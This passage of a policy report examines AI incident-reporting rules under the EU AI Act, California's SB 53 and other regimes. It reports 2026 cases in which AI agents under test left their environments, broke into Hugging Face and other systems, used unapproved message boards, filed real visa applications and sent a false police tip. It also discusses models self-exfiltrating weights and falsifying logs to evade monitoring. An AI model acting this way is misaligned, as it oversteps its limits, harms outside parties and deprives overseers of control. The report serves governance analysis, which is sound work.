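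In the EU, the general Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, so it covers a wider group than California's law does. But it concerns breaches of law, so a worker who reports a danger that the Act permits may not be protected. The AI Office opened its own anonymous reporting channel in November 2025.

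### Studies of what companies disclose

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies that signed the voluntary Seoul commitments had published the safety framework they promised, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

The frameworks that companies did publish left out a great deal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from much older industries. They also measure what companies wrote, so a careful company with a short framework would score poorly. The study came out before SB 53 took effect, so it can serve only as a baseline for judging the law.

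The Future of Life Institute published the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July 2026, half a year after SB 53 came into force. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. The table compares these grades with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December 2025. Overall scores are on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

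| Company | Overall, Dec. 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, Dec. 2025 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B– |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C– |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D– | D– |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | D– |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
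| Mistral | – | 0.33 | – | F |

Among the five large American developers, two framework grades rose, two fell and one stayed the same. These changes are weak evidence of whether SB 53 quickly improved disclosure, because the grades are expert judgements and the institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, added two indicators between editions. Alibaba's framework grade rose although the company has still not published a framework. The reviewers found that the American companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who decides.

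The index also can't reflect what companies tell regulators in private. Mistral, the leading European developer, received an F for its framework, but it has signed the EU Code, under which companies send the AI Office a framework that may never become public. The index can't reflect the test results that Chinese companies file before launch either.

Experience with another California law suggests that companies will respond briefly to broad disclosure requirements. AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all complied by posting disclosures, but in varying detail. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every item in the statute, while Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from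 advertising to YouTube. The paper concludes that publishing a disclosure does not mean the law has achieved its aim.

### Whether publication disciplines developers

Supporters of publication expect it to change how companies behave, even if few people read the documents. A company that must write down its risk thresholds has to choose them before it is under pressure to launch. Once the framework is public, the company's safety staff can cite it in internal disputes, and the attorney general can sue if the company ignores it. The National Law Review already advises developers to match their public commitments to their actual testing and release practices, assign someone to each commitment, and keep evidence of how test results influenced decisions.

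Vague promises would defeat this purpose. Legislators could ask for specific facts instead, as the EU does with its training-data template. This is harder for safety frameworks because nobody yet agrees on the right thresholds, and a fixed form could make poor ones hard to change. The Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. A reasonable compromise would be to let companies choose their thresholds but require them to state each one as a number or a testable condition.

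The law may encourage companies to make vague promises, since only strict ones create legal risk, and companies appear to have noticed. According to TensorFeed, Anthropic and OpenAI now each maintain a voluntary policy, which they can revise at will, and a separate framework written to comply with the statutes. If the more ambitious commitments stay in the voluntary policy, a company's legal duty to follow its own framework may not cover them. The ban on misleading statements could still apply if a company claimed to follow a policy it had abandoned.

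Commercial pressure also weakens safety commitments. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that investors will not tolerate commitments that reduce returns, so even a company founded with safety as its aim must behave increasingly like any other business. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached a danger line. Publication did not prevent this, but it let outsiders see and criticise the change. Researchers have also begun to look for unannounced changes, the subject of *Silent Revision* (2026). Whether criticism harms a company enough to matter depends on its customers and staff, and so far it has not made the four companies restore their pledges.

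Even a precise framework is of limited use if outsiders can't check whether the company follows it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The ban on false statements only partly solves this problem, because someone must first discover that a statement is false. If safeguards blocked only 80% of requests, an employee could report it, but the report would disprove a specific claim only if the company had published or filed a higher figure, such as 95%.

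## When a company must report an incident

An incident report describes what went wrong in practice, rather than what a company plans to do under its safety framework. A law that requires such reports has to specify which events count, how much harm they must cause, when the reporting period starts and how long it lasts, who receives the report, who else may read it, and what the company must do next. The definition of a reportable event matters most, because no deadline, even one of 24 hours, applies to an event outside that definition.

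### The EU's "serious incident"

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these harms:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
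- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough to make an incident reportable, even if the model was not the immediate cause. For example, an incident could qualify if a nurse gave a fatal dose because a chatbot had miscalculated it.

The list doesn't cover cyberattacks well. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) explains that legislators wrote it for AI systems, meaning products built around a model, and didn't adapt it when they added rules for the models themselves. In that context, "property" appears to mean physical objects. If an attacker copies a company's data without damaging its machines, the theft may therefore not count as a serious incident.

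The Commission has tried to close this gap by interpreting the Act broadly. Its 2025 guidelines also count "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as reportable, including self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. The Code of Practice contains similar wording. This reading serves the duty's purpose of keeping officials informed about systemic risks, but neither document binds a court, so a company that preferred not to report could rely on the Act's narrower wording.

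### California's "critical safety incident"

SB 53, in the text reproduced by AGORA, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. "unauthorized access" to a frontier model's weights, or altering or copying them without permission, if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. "loss of control" of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
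4. a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to "subvert the controls or monitoring", under two further conditions.

The category on model weights covers both theft of a model and tampering by intruders. However, the developer does not have to report an incident until someone has been hurt, even if a foreign intelligence service now has the model.

The Institute for Law & AI reads the category of harm from a catastrophic risk as covering only harm that reaches SB 53's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. On this reading, if a terrorist used a model's expert advice to make a chemical weapon that killed 40 people, the developer would not have to report it, because nobody stole the weights and the developer never lost control of the model.

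A loss of control meets the definition if it injures even one person, but not if it causes only financial damage. An agent that escaped its developer's control and wiped $200 million worth of a retailer's data would not meet it, but the same agent would if it disabled a hospital's systems and a patient was hurt as a result.

Deception is the only category of reportable incident under SB 53 that doesn't require harm. For example, an agent might edit a log to hide that it has copied a password. This would not count if it happened in a test designed to see whether the agent would tamper with logs. If it happened during ordinary programming work, it could count, but only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer has to judge whether it does, and SB 53 gives no test for this, so one engineer might see a warning of much worse behaviour where another sees a minor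 fault.

New York's final act uses the same definition. An earlier version tied safety incidents to 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Illinois's act closely follows California's.

### Deadlines and recipients

The table shows the time limits for a first report. The EU figures come from the Code of Practice, so they apply directly only to companies that have signed it.

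| Jurisdiction | Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU | Death | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
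| Illinois, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | State agency |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The state's AI office, DIGIT |
| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| China | Cybersecurity incident ranked "relatively major" or worse | 4 hours for most network operators; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Provincial internet regulator; for critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police |
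| South Korea | Intrusion into a service provider's network | 24 hours | Ministry of Science and ICT or its internet security agency |
| US federal government | Incidents involving AI models | "Immediately", by request of a White House task force | Process still under design |

The 24-hour rule in the American states applies only when an event that already meets the definition of "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk. If thieves stole a model and announced an attack for the next day, SB 53 would not oblige the developer to warn the police, because the theft would not yet have injured anyone.

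China and South Korea appear in the table because of their cybersecurity laws. As of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had enacted duties to report AI incidents specifically, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Illinois enacted one in July. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires incident monitoring but sets no deadline for reports.

China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They cover events that damage networks, information systems or the data in them, and the company must file a full report within 30 days of dealing with the incident. Such rules generally require the operator of the damaged system to report. If a developer's AI agent broke into a bank, the bank would have to report the intrusion, but the developer might not have to.

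### When the clock starts

In California, a developer must report an incident within 15 days of "discovering" it. New York's 72-hour period begins when the developer determines that an incident occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one did. Under the EU Code, the period begins when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Suppose monitors show on Monday that an agent has altered its own logs, and engineers finish their analysis on Friday. In New York, the 72 hours may have started on Monday, which would make the report due on Thursday, before the analysis is complete. The National Law Review therefore advises developers to record when they learned the relevant facts and who assessed them.

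None of these deadlines starts to run until someone notices the event. An Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, but the company detected it only in late September, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Anthropic told the police in early October. A short reporting deadline would have saved only days, because it would not have shortened the two months before detection.

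Outsiders often notice an AI incident before the company does. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined 480 incidents from the public AI Incident Database and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them, or 5%. The true share is probably higher, because problems that companies find and fix quietly rarely reach a public database.

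The study's figure on reporting is less informative. The study found no evidence of a formal report for 82.9% of the incidents to which it applied Article 73 of the AI Act, which sets reporting duties for high-risk systems such as hiring software. But Article 73 had not begun to apply when the study appeared in May 2026, and the study relied on automated searches of public texts, which would miss a confidential report.

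The EU Code requires signatories to watch media reports, research papers and incident databases for signs of incidents, and to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report problems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services but sets no standard for developers' own monitoring. The Institute for Law & AI recommends adding a duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures, so that a company can't avoid reporting incidents by failing to look for them.

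### Confidentiality and follow-up

A California report can be very short. The state's form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A developer that learns more can amend its report but doesn't have to. The Office of Emergency Services must review each report, but SB 53 gives it no power to order a technical investigation.

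An EU signatory has to supply much more, including the chain of events, the harm, the model's involvement and an analysis of the root cause. It updates the AI Office every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then sends a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The short first deadline is more realistic because a company can send a rough account first and explain the cause later.

Both systems keep the reports out of public view. California exempts them from its public records law, though the office and the attorney general may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. From January 2027 the office must also produce an annual report with anonymised totals. SB 53 does not provide for alerting other developers to a flaw that could affect them. The EU's AI Act allows regulators to share such information with their American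 counterparts.

### A theft of model weights with no one hurt

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, 11 January 2027, an engineer at a large developer discovers that outsiders copied the weights of its newest frontier model over the weekend. Nobody has been hurt, and the developer doesn't know who has the files.

If the company has signed the EU Code, it must send the AI Office an initial report within five days, by Saturday. A company that hasn't signed has no fixed deadline, but the Commission would expect a report "without undue delay". If the company had used the stolen model only internally and never released it, even the EU duty would be uncertain, because the Act mainly covers models on the European market.

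California does not require a report here, because the theft has caused no death, injury or catastrophe and the model deceived nobody. New York sets a 72-hour limit for reporting but uses the same definition of an incident, so it requires no report either. Illinois's act should give the same result.

The Asian cybersecurity rules could require the fastest reports. If the developer operates the affected network in China and the theft ranks as "relatively major", for example because the direct loss exceeds 5 million yuan (about $700,000), the developer must report it by 1 p.m. on Monday. A service provider subject to South Korea's network law would have until 9 a.m. on Tuesday. In both cases officials would learn about a break-in, but they might learn little from the form about what the stolen model can do.

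The result in the American states changes if the model sent its own weights to an outside server during routine work and falsified the monitoring records. This could fall into the deception category if the developer concludes that the behaviour shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A report would then be due in New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday, if Monday's facts supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, and in California by 26 January. The same files would have left the company in either case, and human thieves would probably be the more immediate danger because they took the model in order to use it.

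A rule under which California learns of a theft of model weights only after someone dies is hard to defend. In September, Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 called for recommendations on a new definition of a reportable incident. The Institute for Law & AI proposes that developers report the following events whether or not harm results: access to or theft of unreleased weights, a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, and damage to critical infrastructure. A developer can observe these events, whereas "materially increased catastrophic risk" depends on its opinion. The proposal would also cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below SB 53's compute threshold.

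### The US federal process since October 2026

President Trump set up a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026 ("super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI). Within days, the task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents and remedy any harm, calling this a national security duty and not a voluntary step. The statement followed Anthropic's disclosure that a test model had filed visa applications on a live government website. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the news report of the demand specified neither a way to monitor compliance nor sanctions. No federal statute on frontier AI backs the demand, so its force is more political than legal.

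At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to design a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Hoefer. On 17 October, Jay Clayton, the head of the task force, called incident reporting a central priority. Mandatory reporting was under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has until about 1 February 2027, 120 days after its creation, to make recommendations.

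On 16 October, the National Security Agency, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out their two new definitions. A "control incident" occurs when agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator placed on the task or the operator's ability to oversee them. A "control near-miss" is an event in which a control incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable but did not occur.

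In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer system is the target, but in a control incident, the AI system is the source. An agent that made an unauthorised payment or moved a robot arm without permission could qualify even if it hacked nothing and harmed no one. The definition therefore covers many events that SB 53 misses, but not the theft in the example, because people took the model.

The word "uninstructed" may be hard to apply in the first hours after an incident. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so the attack isn't primarily a control incident. The developer may need weeks of analyzing logs to find out whether such a command existed. A reporting rule based on this definition would work better if companies reported first and classified the event afterwards.

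The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that companies should meet any existing legal duties, including those to CISA. They should also voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST and the National Security Agency, and inform the public as early as feasible where appropriate. The practices advise companies to preserve evidence, analyse root causes and make sure that containment works before they restart the agents.

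SB 53 can give federal guidance legal effect. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules if its standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose the substitute would break California law if it failed to meet the federal standard. The October practices are a weak candidate because they let the company decide whether to share anything about a control incident. A firmer process from the task force might qualify.

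The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would set a 72-hour reporting deadline, and three of its four triggers would apply even if no harm had occurred, according to *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*. In early December, discussions between the task force and companies produced dates for the September accord. The companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and the committee that oversees their controls is due to meet by 31 January 2027 (iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026)). The companies' duty to report incidents to the federal government was still based on the October demand.

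### Near misses and small events that add up

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, as safety science does. The EU's statutory definition excludes them, as does most of California's.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined what such choices miss. They built a procedure with eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then applied it to ten documented cases, from state-sponsored hacking to the mass creation of sexualised deepfakes. The procedure assigned five cases to the highest level and two to a lower "alert" level, and discarded three. The researchers then compared SB 53 and the EU Act with the features that had affected these results.

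They found no binding AI rule that requires companies to report near misses in general. California's deception category comes closest, and they identify it as the only trigger in the two laws that clearly applies without confirmed harm. They also say that theft of model weights is reportable in California if it damages property, but that wording comes from the act's whistleblower section. The definition that governs reports to the state mentions only death or bodily injury.

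The paper's best argument against waiting for harm is that nobody may know both that an attack happened and that a model contributed to it. A developer can see that someone has stolen its weights or obtained help with a pathogen, but any attack will happen elsewhere. Victims and police may see the attack without knowing about the model. If the law requires a report only when both facts are known, nobody may be able to make one. The International Health Regulations avoid this problem for certain diseases by requiring a country to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox, whether or not it spreads.

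Neither law provides a way to add up related small incidents. Suppose one model exploited the same software flaw to steal $2 million from each of 600 companies, for a total of $1.2 billion. That exceeds California's $1 billion threshold, but SB 53 refers to damage from "a single incident". If each theft is a separate incident, none reaches the threshold. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures among the field's unsolved problems. EU rules for banks offer a solution by requiring firms to assess computer incidents with the same root cause together.

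Some harms have no identifiable start. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Requiring companies to report every such conversation would be unworkable, but requiring them to report only single events can miss the pattern. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring the rate and requiring a report when it rises unusually. If the normal rate were 0.07% and it reached 0.14% after an update, the company would report the change. Companies would first need common definitions and reliable baselines, which they don't yet have.

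The ten cases can show that these gaps exist but not how often they matter, and the researchers classified each case using their own judgement. The results are also somewhat inconsistent. The deepfake and mental health cases reached the highest level when related events were grouped, because of their combined severity, but the paper also says that neither reached "severe" in any single category of harm. The finding about the laws is more reliable because anyone can check it against the statutes.

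### Broad and narrow triggers

A broad reporting trigger gives officials more warnings, but it can also cause report fatigue, where officials receive so many reports that they overlook the important ones. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a day and its monitors flag one in every thousand. If the law required a report on each flag, officials would receive 1,000 a day from this company alone. Ten analysts who could each study five reports a day would read 5% of them. If the law covered only cases where an agent got past a control, there might be two reports a day, and the analysts could investigate both.

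A narrow trigger avoids this burden but hides patterns across developers. If six developers each had one agent escape from the same kind of test environment, each might dismiss the event as a local mistake, while an authority that received all six reports would suspect a shared flaw.

Companies also have a legal reason to stay quiet about events they needn't report. A candid account records what failed and what engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor could find it as useful as a safety researcher would. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. Even if it does, the reported facts could help prove a breach.

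Aviation has dealt with the same problem by separating accidents from near misses. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same terrain after a similar misunderstanding about when they could descend. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

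The United States created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send accounts of near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details and warns the industry about hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and operators must still notify the authorities of accidents.

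A similar division would suit frontier AI. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal for mandatory reports of the gravest events and voluntary reports of near misses. The mandatory list should include theft of model weights and models escaping a developer's control, even if nobody was hurt, because a company can recognise these events and they are serious in themselves. Protection from penalties would make more sense for lesser near misses. If it also covered the gravest events, a negligent company could escape punishment by reporting them.

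Anonymity would protect AI developers less well than it protects pilots, so legislators who adopted aviation's method would have to say explicitly how courts and regulators may use a near-miss report. NASA receives about 100,000 reports a year, so a pilot's account is hard to trace once the names are removed. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and their competitors could often guess which company a report described. Individual pilots also file most aviation reports and have their own licences at stake, whereas an AI developer would be risking its commercial reputation.

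## How the laws handled the AI agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 several developers learned, sometimes from outsiders, that AI agents under test had reached other organisations' computer systems. The agents stole data and misused websites, but they did not physically injure anyone in the cases below. Most of the reporting duty in California's SB 53 depends on death or injury, so the law applied to almost none of these incidents. The EU's definition is broader and less clear, and it left companies room to decide what to report.

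### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models when agents running on them left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets. About 700 agents took part, according to METR's investigation. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed a breach on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

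California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Three of SB 53's four categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, so they clearly did not apply. It is less clear whether the fourth, deception, applied. METR found that the agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not approved. The test measured hacking, so SB 53's exception for tests designed to provoke deception might not apply. But the behaviour would also have to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the developer judges first. The New York and Illinois acts were not yet in force and use much the same definition. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks, so the lack of a reporting duty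 did not prevent legal action.

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. For OpenAI, this must mean before its own role became public, since Hugging Face had disclosed the breach two weeks earlier. It is unclear whether Article 55 required the notification. The Act's list of harms covers stolen data poorly, and the Commission's broader reading extends to cybersecurity breaches "related to the model", which may or may not include a model's attack on someone else.

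The Commission could not have punished a failure to report in July. The reporting duties had applied since August 2025, but its powers to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines began only on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" and complained that Europe had responded with silence.

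### RubyGems and the German-language website

In May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers revealed this on 11 September and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

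A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had not filed a formal report. Euractiv presents this as a failure to follow EU rules, though its article acknowledges that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. The known facts don't establish that OpenAI broke the rules. If OpenAI's account is correct, the agents caused no serious harm. If the researchers are correct but the attempt failed, it was a near miss, which the Act's definition excludes. OpenAI would have had to report the incident only if the agents did serious damage or if the attempt itself counted as a serious cybersecurity breach.

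OpenAI also did not report a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. This is consistent with OpenAI's reporting, since it formally reported only the Hugging Face attack, the gravest of the three incidents. A narrow interpretation is hard to supervise because the Commission can question the company's judgement only after someone else discovers the event. The Commission had warned developers in early September to take incident reporting seriously. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster.

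### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. OpenAI told the Australian government in September.

Access alone would not trigger a report in California. The EU's definition includes no requirement about where the harm occurs, so an incident in Australia could qualify, but only if it led to one of the listed harms, such as a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

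Australian privacy law requires the organisation that holds personal data to report a serious data breach. Here that duty would normally fall on the agency that runs the portal. The agency may see only an unusual login and be unable to tell that an AI model was behind it, so the government may depend on the developer choosing to explain what happened.

### Anthropic's disclosures of July and October

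Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. According to Anadolu Agency, the tests went back to April and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Anthropic had briefed the Commission before it went public. The EU Code's reporting period starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a report on a months-old breach is not necessarily late. On 18 September Google disclosed a similar case. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), a Gemini model under test had guessed credentials for three real companies that it believed were within the test's scope.

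In the October disclosures, one model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, as Hoefer describes. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been breached. Another model sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, who criticised the roughly two months Anthropic took to detect and report it.

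No frontier AI statute in force clearly required Anthropic to report the visa applications or the police tip. The visa applications hurt nobody and compromised no system. The police tip caused no reported injury either, but it was arguably more dangerous because officers who believe a false report about a homicide may confront an innocent person. The visa case looks like a control incident under the voluntary federal definition published a week after these disclosures, but companies can decline to share such events.

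### Whether the EU Act covers a model under test

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers any of these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service. Lawyers argue that this exemption puts testing outside the Act's reach, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An accidental escape fits that definition poorly, since nobody planned a trial outside the laboratory.

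In September the Commission told Soares that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its main training run. In October a Commission official took a narrower position, quoted in Italian by the technology site Punto Informatico. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, and gave Hugging Face as an example.

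The difference affects what the Commission can ask. Suppose a developer sets up a test environment with a faulty internet filter in March, and a model escapes through it in May. If the duties cover the whole lifecycle, the developer already had to assess and reduce the risk of escape in March. If the Act applies only once the model has escaped, the Commission could ask how the company responded in May but would have trouble faulting the filter. The narrower scope would make the EU's main preemptive rule reactive for models under test.

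The two statements are compatible if the October official was describing an enforcement policy. The Commission may believe that the duties already apply during testing but choose to act only when a model has affected the market. The official's first sentence, about what the Commission "will not apply", supports this interpretation, but the second, about when the Act "becomes applicable", suggests a limit on the law itself.

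Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around concepts such as placing a product on the market. He adds that EU product liability law allows manufacturers to argue in their defense that they never meant the product to leave their control. If an AI model escaped, a court would have to decide whether it is enough that the developer did not want the escape or whether to examine what the developer did to prevent it.

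The lawyers' argument is strongest for a model that the developer has never released and much weaker for one already on sale, because the exemption covers only testing before a model reaches the market. If one of the models in Anthropic's tests was already available to customers and another was internal, the Act could cover the first model's conduct but not the second's, even if both attacked the same company in the same way.

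The official's test also has an odd geographical effect. Hugging Face is an American company, but the official thought the attack on it had affected the EU market. False visa applications in the United States and access to an Australian health portal probably would not count as affecting the EU market. Yet those incidents may reveal the same weakness in a developer's controls, and European customers could be using that developer's model.

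Even if the Act does apply, the Commission's strongest powers suit products on sale, because an unreleased model can't be recalled from customers. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin expects a company could say it had shut the model down and was using another. He would examine whether companies are keeping their commitments under the Code and clarify what precautions regulators can require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the developer fixes a safety problem. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, so the Commission can ask them about those commitments without first settling whether the Act applies. However, a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's scope if the companies contest it.

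Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, believes the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise. He helped write the law, so he has an interest in defending it. The Court of Justice could settle the question of legal powers if a company challenged a decision.

### The Commission's questions in October and November

News reports have sometimes merged several steps into one investigation. The sequence was as follows:

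- 31 July: Commission officials say that OpenAI and Anthropic have briefed them and will supply more information. They have not decided whether to follow up formally.
- Late August: The Commission sends its first formal information requests to AI companies.
- 9 October: The Act's scientific panel holds a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission. The same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that the Commission has demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic.
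- 14 October: Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says in Dublin that the AI Office has sent requests on security, external evaluation and monitoring of use. She doesn't name the recipients. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks.
- 6 November: The Commission sends both companies further questions, specifically about the incidents.
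- 9 November: Virkkunen reveals the new questions to Portuguese journalists in Lisbon.

It is unclear whether the Commission sent a separate request in October. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents and that the AI Office sent its requests after finding the documents insufficient. But the three topics Virkkunen listed in Dublin match those of the August requests, as described in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In Lisbon she mentioned only two rounds, one in August to all the main companies and one on 6 November to these two companies. The October reports may therefore describe the August requests.

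"Investigating" also seems to have meant gathering information. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that information requests always come first and that investigations are possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as collecting information about incidents from the companies.

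In November, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk writes. Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had reported incidents but said the Commission lacked complete information. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, the Commission had sometimes learned of cases from the press, and the companies themselves sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing.

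She also told the journalists that companies must always report any incident, but the Act requires them to report only serious ones. If the Commission wants to hear about every escape, as her remark suggests, it needs either a very broad reading of the current text or a new definition. A stricter definition would not solve the other problem she raised, because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

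### GovAI's seven recommendations

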